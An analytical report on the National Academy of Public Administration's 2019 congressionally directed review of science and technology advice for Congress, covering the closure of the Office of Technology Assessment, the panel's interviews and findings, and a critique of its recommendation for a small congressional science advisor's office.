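# The National Academy of Public Administration's 2019 study of science and technology advice for the US Congress

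## Why did Congress commission the study, and how was it carried out?

In 2018 the United States Congress ordered an independent study of where it gets its advice on science and technology, and whether it needed a separate body to supply more. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a congressionally chartered nonprofit that studies how government is run, carried out the study. Five NAPA fellows signed the report, *Science and Technology Policy Assessment: A Congressionally Directed Review*, in October 2019. It recommended that Congress strengthen two of its existing agencies and add a small advisory office, rather than start with a new agency.

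### The agency that Congress closed

Congress had once had such a separate body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created OTA in 1972, after a decade in which members complained that they depended on the executive branch for technical advice about programs the executive branch wanted them to fund. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's speech in the founding House debate: "We in the Congress are constantly outmanned and outgunned." OTA's main product was the technology assessment, a long, externally reviewed study that examined a technology's likely effects and laid out policy options, leaving the choice to Congress.

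OTA published about 750 items before it closed, a much-quoted figure that includes background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Warner (1984) wrote in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that OTA finished 15 to 20 full assessments a year, each taking one to two years and costing $500,000 on average. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties in each chamber, set OTA's policies and approved full assessments before release. The director sat on the board without a vote, and the chair alternated between the House and Senate.

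In 1995 a new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich set out to shrink government, and Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The office closed on 29 September. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so funding the office again might be enough to bring it back.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which Congress founded in 1921, audits and evaluates federal programs. Since 2002 it has also produced technology assessments, beginning with a pilot study of biometrics for border security. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), a department of the Library of Congress with about 600 staff, answers members' questions in confidence and publishes background reports. It handled 62,769 confidential requests in fiscal 2018. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are not part of Congress and, despite the similar name, have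 no connection with NAPA. They convene panels of experts to agree on recommendations, mostly under contract to federal agencies.

OTA's critics mainly argued that these other bodies already did its work. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the 1995 spending bill, praised OTA's "invaluable service" on the House floor, but in the same speech called its work a serious duplication, since GAO and CRS both had science staff. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, while CRS was busy with members' requests. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later argued that the National Academies also differed from OTA because they tell Congress what to do, while many members would rather see the options with the pros and cons of each. Events after 1995 mostly support OTA's defenders. GAO did not publish its first assessment for another seven years, and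 one analysis that CRS reviewed found that Congress used the National Academies more often for a short while, then returned to its old level of use.

The complaint that OTA's reports were slow is harder to dismiss. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that they too often arrived well after the decisions they were meant to inform. OTA's staff also gave briefings and testimony and wrote shorter memoranda, as its supporters point out, but this didn't make the reports any quicker.

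Critics also accused OTA of bias. The best-known case is an April 1984 background paper by Ashton Carter, a consultant to OTA, on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Carter judged the prospect of a successful defense with beam weapons too remote to be a basis for national policy. The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing numerous errors. Warner objected that Carter was unsympathetic to missile defense from the start, that OTA had published sensitive material after only an informal security check, and that the board had never approved the paper. OTA's rules didn't require the board's approval, because the paper was not a full assessment and its cost of $29,700 was within the $30,000 the director could spend on his own authority.

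OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him to let it stand. Warner considered them unsympathetic to missile defense too. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House, defended OTA in 2016, saying its staff could see that the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so." The episode is better evidence of a gap in OTA's procedures than of slanted assessments, and Warner himself thought the agency's overall quality control was as careful as that of its sister agencies. Still, Democrats had controlled Congress for most of OTA's existence, and having a board split evenly between the parties did not persuade many Republicans that the agency was neutral.

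### Two mandates in one document

Members introduced bills to restore OTA's funding in nearly every Congress from 2001 on, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, an advocacy fact sheet. None succeeded, but the campaign had new energy by 2018. Kevin Kosar, one of the campaigners, attributed this partly to members' embarrassing performances at hearings on social media. In his *testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives Committee on Appropriations*, Kosar's ally Zach Graves, a policy analyst, asked for a study of what it would take to re-establish an independent technology assessment function and suggested that NAPA could write it.

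Both chambers took up the idea in different forms, which Kosar compared in the R Street Institute's *GAO versus the ghost of OTA*. House appropriators wanted CRS to hire NAPA, while Senate appropriators wanted GAO to hire NAPA and to build a more prominent science office of its own. The Senate's version of the study was also broader and would have had NAPA evaluate OTA's past work along with that of CRS and GAO, and weigh options that included re-establishing "previous agencies." In *Clarifying Differences in Report Language in Conducting a Technology Assessment Study*, a letter to the four lawmakers in charge, Graves, Kosar and Schuman asked them to settle who would oversee the work and what it would cover.

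The settlement came in September 2018 in the conference report on H.R. 5895, a spending bill for fiscal 2019. (A conference report is the document in which negotiators from the two chambers set out the final bill and their instructions to agencies.) In U.S. Congress' *House Report 115-929* the negotiators chose the House's study and directed CRS to engage NAPA "or a similar external entity." They set three tasks:

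- list the resources on science and technology policy already available to members within the legislative branch, GAO included;
- assess the potential need for a separate entity to give nonpartisan advice on science and technology;
- say whether such an entity would duplicate existing services.

In the preamble to these instructions, the negotiators mention dozens of requests to restore OTA's funding, but the tasks themselves do not mention the agency. When NAPA restated the second task in its own report, it added the words "such as the former Office of Technology Assessment." The Senate's demand for an evaluation of OTA's record had been dropped. These omissions bear on the later charge that the panel never properly considered reviving the agency.

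The negotiators also kept the Senate's plan for GAO. They encouraged the agency to create its new science office and gave it 180 days to submit a detailed plan. In January 2019 GAO announced a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA), and in April it sent Congress a plan to expand the team from 49 people to 70 by the end of the fiscal year, and perhaps to 140 later. GAO's chief scientist, Tim Persons, told a reporter that his agency had been "doing that OTA mission since 2002." Kosar complained that GAO was acting as if Congress had already decided who should do technology assessment, and he urged appropriators to make clear that they had not.

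NAPA was therefore comparing unlike options. By the time most of the work was under way, one had a staff, a budget and a growth plan, while a new agency was still only a proposal. CRS was also in an awkward position, because it commissioned the study and was one of the agencies under review. Nothing in the record suggests that CRS steered the findings, but it would have been easy to put more distance between the client and the agencies being reviewed.

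### The panel and its method

Elizabeth Fretwell, a former city manager of Las Vegas, chaired the panel. Its other members were James Hendler, a computer scientist who had worked at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; Michael McCord, a former chief financial officer of the Defense Department who had earlier worked for congressional committees; Kathleen Peroff, formerly of the White House budget office; and David Rejeski, who had run a science and technology program at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars. A professional study team did the research under the panel's direction. The report is dated 31 October 2019 and was released two weeks later. The National Academy of Public Administration (2019) dated its press release 13 November, while the U.S. Congress' *Division E Legislative Branch Appropriations* (2019) gives the 14th.

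The team asked what support on science and technology Congress needs, what it receives from within the legislative branch, how large the gap is, and how Congress could close it with as little duplication as possible. To assess need, the team interviewed current and former members and staff, and collected figures from which need could be inferred, such as the long decline in committee staff. It also read agency policies, examined assessments by OTA and GAO, and looked at how other legislatures get technical advice. The panel used this evidence to classify Congress's needs, compare them with the support available, and score three options for filling the gaps.

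The team interviewed 127 people, including officials of the technology assessment offices that serve the British and German parliaments, former OTA staff, academics, and all three signatories of the letter to appropriators. The report lists 23 interviewees from CRS and 17 from GAO, so nearly a third of the sample worked for the two agencies that stood to grow under the panel's advice. The team needed to know what the agencies did and whether they were willing to do more, but much of what the panel learned about their abilities came from the agencies themselves. The panel had little alternative with CRS, because most of CRS's work for members is confidential. The panel acknowledged that this limited its analysis.

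Congress itself is thinly represented among the interviewees. Thomas (2019), in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, counted 24 current congressional staff and one sitting member, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who wanted OTA back. The list in the report supports a count of 22 current staff, plus one former staffer and four former members. The former members did represent both sides of the dispute over OTA, with Gingrich and Walker on one side and Holt, who had spent years trying to revive the office, on the other.

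The 22 were an unusual cross-section. Sixteen worked for committees, and four of those were clerks of the appropriations subcommittees that handle the legislative branch's budget and whose bill had ordered the study. The other six worked in the personal offices of five Democratic members. Counting Foster, the team heard from six of the 535 members' offices, none of them Republican. The team did hear Republican views from committee staff and former members, but their jobs and needs differ from those of a legislative assistant in a first-term member's office.

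The panel acknowledged that the study team would have liked many more interviews, across both parties, and had approached dozens of additional offices. Some never replied despite repeated attempts, and others said they were "simply too busy to speak with the study team." The panel said almost everyone who studies Congress has the same trouble. For example, the Congressional Management Foundation sent 1,900 questionnaires to congressional staff for a 2016 survey and got 206 back. The panel also stressed the quality of the interviews it did get and the "consistent narrative" that came out of them.

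A sample of a couple of dozen well-informed people is probably good enough for finding out what kinds of help congressional staff want, since such a group will usually mention most of the needs that matter. Agreement between committee staff and personal staff adds some support. But the sample can't show how common each need is. The panel's chapter on needs refers to what "several" staffers wanted and gives no tallies, which would have meant little with so few people. Offices that find an hour to discuss science advice are also likely to care more about it than offices that don't, so the consistency of the narrative is weaker evidence than it seems.

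The panel took the refusals as a sign of poor absorptive capacity, its term for the ability of members and staff to take in and use advice. That may well be right, since an office too busy for an interview may also be too busy to read a 200-page assessment. But an office could equally have refused because it was content with what CRS already sends it or had no interest in the subject, and each of these reasons would call for a different remedy. The panel had to turn to indirect measures for evidence that did not depend on who answered the team's emails, chiefly records of how many people Congress employs and how they spend their time.

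## What did the panel find that Congress lacked?

The panel concluded that Congress did not have enough of some kinds of advice and was poorly equipped to use the advice it already had.

### Six kinds of support

The study team sorted the requests it heard about into six kinds. The table follows the National Academy of Public Administration's classification.

| Kind of support | What Congress wants | Time | Length | Provider | Panel's verdict |
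|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | Facts, figures and short overviews | One hour to three weeks | 1–5 pages | CRS | Generally meets the need |
| Networking | Access to outside experts | Ongoing | – | None named | Modest gap |
| Consultation | Personal advice from experts, with recommendations on request | Ongoing | – | CRS | Modest gap |
| Short-to-medium-term reports | Policy options based on fresh interviews | 1–12 months | 3–20 pages | CRS and GAO, as a sideline | Modest gap |
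| Technology assessments | Long, externally reviewed studies | 12–24 months | 50–200 pages | GAO | Generally meets the need |
| Horizon scanning | Early notice of emerging technologies | 6–18 months | 20–60 pages | None | Gap |

The panel used "modest gap" to mean that members of Congress and their staff wanted more of something, but it didn't estimate how much more. One such gap was in short-to-medium-term reports, which CRS and GAO both wrote on request but neither treated as a main part of its work.

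The panel considered all six kinds important, but it found the strongest demand across Congress for quick answers, networking and consultation. Detailed studies mattered most to the committees that write major technology legislation, such as Commerce, Judiciary and Armed Services. Horizon scanning had the clearest gap in supply, but interviewees saw it as less urgent than the rest, though a few strongly supported it.

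Congressional staff could get short factual summaries from CRS, but they mostly had to find technical experts for themselves. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings made with machine learning, were one issue already before Congress in 2019. If a constituent asks what her senator is doing about them, the staffer drafting the reply needs a page or two of facts within days, which CRS can supply. A committee planning a hearing on deepfakes also needs the names of people who know how to detect them. Staff told the study team that they would like a standing roster of experts and a single office to call.

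A member drafting a bill against deepfakes needs more personal help, such as an expert who can warn that a ban might also cover satire. CRS analysts will explain the likely effects of a proposal in confidence, but they don't make value judgments. Several members and staff wanted an expert who would tell them "you need to do this." Some interviewees cited as an example the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, who help members write tax bills at every stage and estimate how much revenue each version would raise.

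The committee handling the bill might also want a short report on its options while it could still change the text. The panel's model for this was the POSTnote, a four-to-six-page briefing from the British Parliament's science office, which can draw on 20 to 30 interviews and still appear in under three months. A full technology assessment would take a year or two and could examine whether detection can keep up with forgery and how fakes might affect elections. Horizon scanning would have been useful much earlier, when deepfakes were still mainly a research topic.

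The panel knew about GAO's new Center for Strategic Foresight but concluded that the agency lacked the staff to scan science and technology systematically for Congress. CRS did some "anticipatory" work, but looked no more than two legislative cycles ahead. GAO did not accept that nobody was scanning the horizon. Persons (2019), in *Science and Technology*, his written testimony for a House hearing that December, described the agency's scanning as continuous and listed deepfakes among the subjects the center was studying.

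Both accounts can be right, because the panel was looking for a regular report to Congress and an agency responsible for writing it, while Persons was describing how GAO's staff keep up with their fields. But a subject Congress was already dealing with is a weak example of early warning.

The panel's conclusion about technology assessments is harder to reconcile with its own evidence. GAO had published 18 in 17 years, while OTA had finished 15 to 20 a year by Warner's count. Interviewees disagreed about the quality of GAO's assessments, and the National Academy of Public Administration found no agreed way to measure it. GAO's past assessments had also left out policy options, which had been central to OTA's work.

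Persons addressed both points at the hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020). He said GAO had begun adding policy options that year, most recently in a study of irrigated agriculture. He also warned against comparing totals, because GAO uses "technology assessment" for one precisely defined product and covers other science and technology questions in other reports. This explains some of the difference in output, but Warner's figure already excluded OTA's background papers and memoranda. The panel's case would have been stronger if it had said that GAO supplied the right kind of study without implying that it supplied enough of them.

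### Could GAO do OTA's work?

Some interviewees doubted that an audit agency was suited to technology assessment. Auditors look back at a program and check it against set standards, while people assessing a technology have to look ahead and come up with policy options as well as evaluate them. Many interviewees also thought GAO's methods for assessments and audits looked very similar.

GAO officials answered that the agency's role had changed before. Congress created it mainly to check payment vouchers, and in the early 1970s it began evaluating programs and hired scientists, actuaries and policy analysts. The officials also cited the agency's long-range budget forecasts and said that its assessments used scenarios and a form of the Delphi method, a structured way of polling experts. They said that assessments and audits shared a quality-control framework, but that government auditing standards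 did not apply to assessments and that every assessment went to outside reviewers.

The panel did not find the two kinds of work incompatible, though it thought GAO would need time to become the place where members take their scientific questions. Michael McCord, who represented the panel at the hearing, said people may not speak openly to GAO about their work if they think it could later use the conversation against them in an audit. He acknowledged that this suspicion might be unfair to GAO, and nobody at the hearing gave an example of it happening.

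The scientists and engineers in GAO's STAA team both audited federal science programs and wrote assessments, and several interviewees feared that assessments would get less attention when the team was busy. GAO officials acknowledged the risk and said they planned guidance that would give assessments priority. The panel was concerned enough to propose a separate team inside the agency.

Other interviewees thought that leading scientists would not want to work at GAO. GAO officials replied that they had no major difficulty hiring, and that 48 percent of the staff working on assessments held doctorates in science and technology fields. The panel found no structural barrier to bringing in outside experts for short assignments.

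Another complaint was about access to GAO, which mainly serves committee chairs and ranking members (the most senior members from the minority party) and gives their requests priority. Bill Foster told the hearing that members without much seniority were commonly frustrated because GAO often can't get to their requests. GAO pointed out that anyone can read its reports online and that its staff will brief any member on past work. Persons told the hearing that all Congress had to do was "just ask the question." A junior member who asks may have a helpful conversation with GAO but won't get a new study. OTA had not been much more open, since it also worked mainly for committees. Foster's bill to revive it would have let any member request an assessment.

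Peter Blair worked at OTA from 1983 to 1996, finishing as an assistant director, and in 2019 he ran the National Academies' engineering and physical sciences division. He told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that GAO had yet to match OTA in some ways. OTA had drawn on outside experts through advisory panels, contractors and workshops, and had recruited staff to suit each assessment. GAO made modest use of outsiders by comparison. OTA had also put its work through rigorous external review, while GAO still relied mostly on internal checks.

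Finally, Blair compared who had requested the two agencies' assessments. OTA's board commissioned assessments at the request of both parties' leaders on the relevant committees, usually in both chambers. Blair said that the relevant committees had not formally requested most of GAO's assessments, and that none had come from a bipartisan request by committees in both chambers.

Persons called Blair a friend who kept GAO accountable, but he rejected any suggestion that the agency's work was irrelevant to committees, since nearly a dozen had requested it. He said GAO had used the National Academies to find experts since 2001 and was building links with universities. The day before the hearing, GAO had released a draft handbook on designing assessments and opened it to public comment for a year.

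The panel had described a fuller system of outside review at GAO than Blair did. By its account, GAO convenes 15 to 25 experts for each assessment to advise on its scope and methods and later review the draft. This answers part of Blair's criticism, although the panel's description came largely from GAO and neither side offered a detailed comparison of reports. Persons did not answer the point about bipartisan requests. Even if a dozen committees each want something from GAO, both parties in both chambers may never ask for the same study. A joint request makes a study harder for either party to dismiss, though OTA's history suggests that it offers limited protection.

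### Too little time and too few staff

The panel's other main finding was that Congress had a limited ability to absorb and use the advice it received. Some interviewees considered this a larger problem than any shortage of advice, and blamed Congress's own hiring, personnel policies and procedures. Many of them saw the debate over whether to revive OTA or improve GAO and CRS as a distraction. McCord told the hearing that no organization could create more time in a member's day.

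The National Academy of Public Administration supported the finding with long-run figures, most of them from the Brookings Institution's *Vital Statistics on Congress*.

| Measure | Years compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff of standing committees | 1981 to 2015 | Down 38% (1,361 jobs) |
| CRS staff | 1979 to 2015 | Down 28% (238 jobs) |
| GAO staff | 1979 to 2015 | Down 44% (2,314 jobs) |
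| Committee and subcommittee meetings | 1979–80 to 2015–16 | Down 63% |
| Share of senators' personal staff based in their home states | 1979 to 2016 | Up from 24% to 43% |

Committees that handle technology policy lost staff at different rates. The House Energy and Commerce Committee lost 45 percent of its staff and the Senate Judiciary Committee lost 59 percent, but the House Judiciary Committee lost only 19 percent. Staff also moved to home-state offices, which mostly deal with constituents, whose messages had multiplied with email. Members' office budgets did not grow to match, so more work for constituents left less money for policy experts in Washington.

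Low pay made it harder for Congress to keep the experts it had. The panel estimated that legislative assistants and directors earned about a third less than people in comparable executive branch jobs. Some technologists who came to Congress through the TechCongress fellowship took pay cuts of as much as 70 percent. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who used to run a business where people stayed for 25 years, told the hearing that he could count on keeping the young people he hired for perhaps 18 months.

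Few members could make up for this with their own knowledge. CRS had found that 17 of the 535 members had a professional background related to science and technology, not counting medical professionals. They were eleven engineers, four venture capitalists, a physicist and a chemist.

These figures are good evidence that Congress has fewer people to work on policy of any kind and spends less time in committee, but they don't show the effect of closing OTA. Most of the series begin about fifteen years before the 1995 closure, and the percentages compare only the first and last years, so it's unclear how much of each fall came before OTA closed. The figures also aren't specific to science. GAO lost more jobs than CRS and the committees combined, yet it took up technology assessment during the same period. Some people, including CRS staff, attributed the fall in CRS's numbers to computers and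 the internet making work more efficient.

CRS set up a Science Policy Research Division in 1964, then disbanded it in 1999 and moved the staff to other units. The panel did not report how many science specialists CRS had before and after, which would have been more useful here than the agency's total headcount.

The panel also cited the Congressional Management Foundation's 2016 survey, in which 81 percent of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise "very important." Only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had, but another 44 percent were "somewhat satisfied," so about two-thirds were at least fairly content. The survey is weak evidence because so few people answered it. The foundation had 184 usable replies from 1,900 questionnaires after it dropped the more junior respondents, and about a quarter of the respondents worked in state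 or district offices. The panel presented the satisfaction figures as answers about science and technology support, although the figure on importance was about policy expertise in general.

A team at Harvard reached a similar conclusion in September 2019, a month before the panel finished. The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress* drew on interviews, surveys and focus groups with more than 140 people, including former members, current and former staff, scientists and lobbyists. It described a gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. Congress had not paid for enough experienced staff to evaluate the information, and much of the advice it received was biased, too dense to use quickly, or unclear about what it meant for policy.

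Laura Manley, who directed the project, told the hearing that choosing between outside expertise and better-equipped staff was a "false choice." Even an office with access to the world's best experts needs someone who can judge between them when they disagree. The Harvard team offered its work as an overview to stimulate discussion, not as a complete account of what Congress needs.

Persons was impressed that the two groups had reached the same conclusion about absorptive capacity independently, but they were not entirely independent. NAPA's study team had interviewed Manley, and the panel cited the Harvard work in its report. Both groups also relied heavily on people already interested in how Congress gets its advice. Their agreement is still some evidence for the conclusion, because Manley's team began by asking how members and staff find and use information rather than whether to bring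 back OTA.

The two groups differed on whether Congress needed a new institution to supply expertise. The Belfer Center team first recommended a support agency devoted to science and technology, with leaders from both parties and both chambers. At the hearing, however, Manley said that Congress could either strengthen agencies such as GAO or revive and modernize OTA. Speaking for herself, she added that changing a large institution's culture from within is very difficult, and that the most successful technology startups she had worked with had designed what their users needed from the ground up.

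## Why did the panel prefer a small advisory office to a new agency, and does its reasoning hold?

The panel assumed that a new agency would serve Congress very well, but advised against creating one mainly because it doubted that the agency would last.

### Three options

The panel compared three ways to fill the gaps it had found. One was simply to strengthen GAO and CRS. GAO would add short-to-medium-term reports and an annual horizon scan to its technology assessments. CRS would keep giving quick answers and consultation, and both would help staff find outside experts.

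Another option was to create a new agency, which would write short-to-medium-term reports, identify emerging issues and maintain a network of experts for all members of Congress. GAO would still write technology assessments, and CRS's role would hardly change.

The panel's last option was to strengthen GAO and CRS and create a small Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor (OCSTA). GAO would write the reports, while OCSTA would look for emerging issues and help Congress make better use of the advice it received.

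The panel graded each option on feasibility, viability and desirability, using a framework from the innovation firm Doblin. Feasibility meant the cost and time of setting the option up. Viability meant how well it would withstand political opposition and avoid duplicating other work. Desirability meant how well it would meet Congress's needs, judging by the quality of its staff, its working methods and its reputation. These are the grades in the National Academy of Public Administration's report:

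| Option | Feasibility | Viability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen GAO and CRS | High | High | Medium |
| Create a new agency | Medium | Low | High |
| Strengthen both and add OCSTA | Medium | High | High |

Only feasibility had numerical thresholds. A high grade meant a cost of up to $1–2 million and no more than a year to set up. A medium grade meant up to $8–10 million and one to two years. A low grade meant $10 million or more and over two years. The panel gave desirability extra weight but did not say how much.

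The panel rated strengthening GAO and CRS only medium for desirability because of doubts about GAO's audit culture and junior members' limited access to GAO. It could not observe a new agency at work, so it assumed the agency would perform to a high standard, an assumption it called "reasonable, if not even generous." It rated the OCSTA plan medium for feasibility because Congress would have to pass a law, find the money and hire an advisor.

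### What the panel recommended

The panel chose the plan for an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor (OCSTA), based in the Capitol. House and Senate leaders would jointly appoint the advisor, an eminent figure respected in government, universities and industry. The office would start with about $5 million a year and up to ten staff. It would publish an annual horizon scan, and members' offices could ask it for help when they couldn't find the right expert. McCord expected it to contract out some of the research at first.

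OCSTA would recruit and pay science advisors to work for the major committees, in addition to its own ten staff. The panel thought a committee that handles a lot of science should have a science advisor just as it has a lawyer. The advisor could suggest experts to call and could explain what a long GAO study meant for a bill. McCord told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that he would regret it if committees ended up with separate Democratic and Republican advisors.

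The advisor would have no power to direct GAO or CRS, but would chair a coordinating council with representatives of both agencies and the National Academies. The council would meet quarterly to share plans and avoid duplicating work.

GAO would set up a dedicated team inside STAA for technology assessments and short-to-medium-term reports, and the team's members would do no audits. The panel let GAO propose another way to handle the clash of cultures. It also wanted GAO to learn from the British Parliament's POSTnotes and to use more outside reviewers, though it recognized that the added review would slow reports down. Committees would still get priority for new studies. CRS would offer more quick answers and consultation, and advertise both more.

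After 24 months, an independent body would review the results, looking especially at whether GAO had enough money and had developed the skills it needed. It would also consider whether to bring all the science support together under OCSTA.

The panel's other recommendations were for Congress itself. It suggested higher pay, better training and targeted recruiting for staff with scientific backgrounds. It also wanted more fellows and more people on loan from executive agencies. However, fellows usually leave after a year, and people on loan may feel loyal to the agency that decides their promotions. Committees could also set up informal groups of outside experts, as the Senate Intelligence Committee had done. In December 2018 that committee released its advisors' reports on Russian influence campaigns on social media, without needing its members to agree on a text.

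The panel also recommended longer series of hearings and more open floor debate, so that members outside the sponsoring committee could offer amendments to science bills. It cited nearly a dozen hearings in the early 1980s on AT&T's corporate structure, which laid the groundwork for legislation in both chambers. It urged Congress to put the whole package into law because the debate would educate members, though Congress could do much of it without legislation. Don Beyer pointed out at the hearing that floor time was very scarce, and McCord had no ready solution.

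Most of these changes would help Congress whichever option it chose. However, of the three options, only the OCSTA plan included committee advisors. A new agency could also have recruited them, but the panel never scored that combination.

### How the grades add up

The panel used no numbers, but a simple illustration shows what its choice depended on. Suppose a high grade is worth 3 points, a medium 2 and a low 1:

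| Option | All criteria equal | Desirability counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen GAO and CRS | 8 | 10 |
| Create a new agency | 6 | 9 |
| Strengthen both and add OCSTA | 8 | 11 |

With equal weights, the OCSTA plan ties with strengthening GAO and CRS alone. It wins only because desirability counts for more.

The panel gave the new agency and the OCSTA plan the same grades for feasibility and desirability, so putting more weight on desirability does not close the gap between them. Their grades differ only in viability. If the panel had graded the new agency's viability high, the two would tie at any weighting.

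Some of the other grades are doubtful. The panel rated strengthening GAO and CRS as highly feasible, which by its own thresholds meant a cost of no more than about $2 million. Persons told the hearing that GAO's team of 70 cost about $15 million a year and that doubling it would roughly double the cost. McCord said the panel had not estimated the cost of a larger GAO team. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, put OTA's peak budget at $22 million, or about $37 million in 2019 dollars, for around 140 full-time employees. GAO's planned team of 140 would therefore be about as large as OTA was and not much cheaper.

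The panel may have been thinking only of one-off costs. But if the cost of a larger GAO team counts, strengthening GAO and CRS loses its advantage in feasibility, and the OCSTA plan scores higher even when the criteria are weighted equally.

The high grade for the OCSTA plan's desirability is harder to defend. GAO would still write the reports, keep its audit culture and give committees priority. The panel's definition of a medium grade included cases where "some concerns among stakeholders exist," and OCSTA would not remove these concerns. The case for a higher grade is that OCSTA would add horizon scanning and committee advisors, which Congress lacked. But with a medium grade, the OCSTA plan would fall one point behind the option of only strengthening GAO and CRS, whatever the weight on desirability.

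### Would a new agency be easier to cut?

The panel gave the new agency a low grade for viability partly because Congress could legislate without it. By contrast, the budget committees need the Congressional Budget Office's analysis to finish the annual budget resolution, and Congress needs the Joint Committee on Taxation for tax bills. Some interviewees said OTA's reports had never been critical to Congress's decisions, and the panel expected a new agency to have the same weakness. The panel also worried that three agencies working on science would duplicate each other's work and compete for money.

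This is a reasonable worry, but it applies to OCSTA too. Congress can pass a bill without a horizon scan or a science advisor. The panel graded OCSTA's viability high because a small office would be adaptable, make Congress's work on science more visible and coordinate GAO and CRS. These are good qualities, but they don't explain how the office would survive a hostile majority.

OTA was closed even though it took less than one percent of the legislative branch's budget. Graves and Schuman argue that Republican leaders closed it mainly as a symbol, to give themselves moral authority for deeper cuts in the executive branch. Even the Heritage Foundation's witness at a 1995 appropriations hearing, who wanted OTA closed, said that it did "good work and useful work." An office with ten staff and few defenders would be even easier to cut as a symbol.

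A better defense of the panel's grade is that GAO and CRS would do most of the work under the OCSTA plan. If a later Congress closed OCSTA, it would lose the horizon scan and the committee advisors but keep the reports. Closing the new agency would also end the short-to-medium-term reports and the network of experts, although GAO's assessments and CRS's answers would continue. This might justify grading the new agency one step lower, but two steps seems too many. If the new agency got a medium for viability, it would still score below the OCSTA plan, but by only one point.

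The panel's critics thought it had overlooked the people who would defend a new agency. Yuri Beckelman was deputy chief of staff to Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat who had sponsored a bill to revive OTA. Thomas reported that at an event for the report's release, Beckelman called the advisor's office "much less defendable than an OTA that's set up with a bipartisan board." He argued that board members would defend such an agency, as would the people who used its work.

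Schuman and Graves made a similar argument in *Evaluating the 2019 NAPA Report on S&T Policy Assessment and Resources* (2019). *OTA Revival Hits A Wall* (2019), a news article on the hearing, quotes their complaint that the panel had not considered how an agency's governance can shield its analysts from political criticism. They conceded that OTA's board had failed to save the agency, but said the board had built bipartisan support that nearly saved it.

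There is some evidence for this. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican on the board, defended OTA on the Senate floor in 1995 as "one of the few truly neutral sources of information for the Congress." An attempt to move OTA's functions to CRS also nearly succeeded, but the Librarian of Congress opposed it. It's hard to tell how much of this support the board created, since members who already valued scientific advice were probably more likely to join it. Still, the panel should have considered a board for both the new agency and OCSTA. Having party leaders appoint the advisor jointly might show that both sides approved the choice, but it would not give a dozen members a continuing stake in the office.

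The panel was right that opposition to OTA had not gone away. Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, brought up the 1984 missile defense paper at the hearing and said it would take a compelling argument to persuade most people in his district to restart an agency "which failed before."

Other conservatives were more open to the idea. Takano's bill had a Republican cosponsor in the Senate, Thom Tillis. In the R Street Institute's *Options for Improved Science and Technology Advice for Congress* (2019), a letter to the committee, Anthony Mills and Zach Graves acknowledged "legitimate anxieties" on the right about new expert bureaucracies. They argued that conservatives could still support more expertise in Congress, through either OTA or GAO, because neither can issue regulations and both would help members oversee the agencies that do. The evidence suggests that a new agency would face opposition,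 but not that all Republicans would oppose it.

### The argument from 25 years of inaction

At the hearing, McCord denied that the panel opposed reviving OTA. He suggested that the ideal might be 500 or 1,000 people working only on science and technology. But Congress had chosen not to revive OTA for some 25 years, and he doubted that it would now fund the agency and keep supporting it.

Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat with a master's degree in biochemical engineering, asked McCord for a reason that wasn't political. McCord answered that a more modest approach was more likely to succeed. He denied that this was a political judgment, but then brought up the 25 years again. Casten replied that Congress had also failed for 25 years to get serious about climate change, and that this was no reason for inaction.

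Casten had used OTA's reports as a young consultant in the late 1990s to look up the theoretical limits of new energy technologies. He told the committee that after the agency closed, the government hired his firm, at higher rates, to do analysis that OTA used to provide. "We just got dumber," he said. One consultant's experience can't show what the closure cost overall, but doing without OTA had costs too, and the panel did not try to estimate them.

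Beckelman complained that it wasn't NAPA's job to decide what Congress could defend. Congress had not asked NAPA to judge whether Congress would be willing to pay for a separate entity. Even so, a panel recommending a new institution could hardly ignore what had happened to the last one. The panel's report would have been more useful if it had first said what Congress needed and then, separately, what Congress was likely to accept. Instead, the panel considered politics in two of its three grades. It discussed the difficulty of winning political support for a new agency under feasibility, which it had defined as cost and time, and discussed political opposition again under viability.

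The history also doesn't favor OCSTA. By the panel's own account, the only efforts to succeed since 1995 expanded existing agencies. OCSTA would be a new body, so the record supports strengthening GAO and CRS alone. OTA had a legal advantage over OCSTA because its founding law was still in force. Congress would only have to fund it and, as the Congressional Research Service noted, re-form its board and outside advisory council.

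### Did the panel assess OTA at all?

Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, told the hearing that NAPA's study team had admitted to committee staff that it had not fully considered reviving OTA and had assumed that GAO would do that work. "I would not say we didn't assess it," McCord replied, though he agreed that it was hard to compare an agency that had not existed for 25 years with an existing GAO team. The Congressional Research Service, which had commissioned the study, supported Bonamici's account in its 2020 history of OTA, which reports that NAPA said it had not evaluated the option, because Congress had been building up technology assessment at GAO since 2002.

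The two accounts differ mainly because the panel used OTA's name for a different kind of agency. A footnote in its report equates the "new agency" with a re-funded OTA, but the agency the panel described would not have written technology assessments, OTA's main product, because the panel had decided that GAO already met that need. The panel therefore assessed a new science agency, as McCord said, but not the revival of OTA that Bonamici and Takano wanted.

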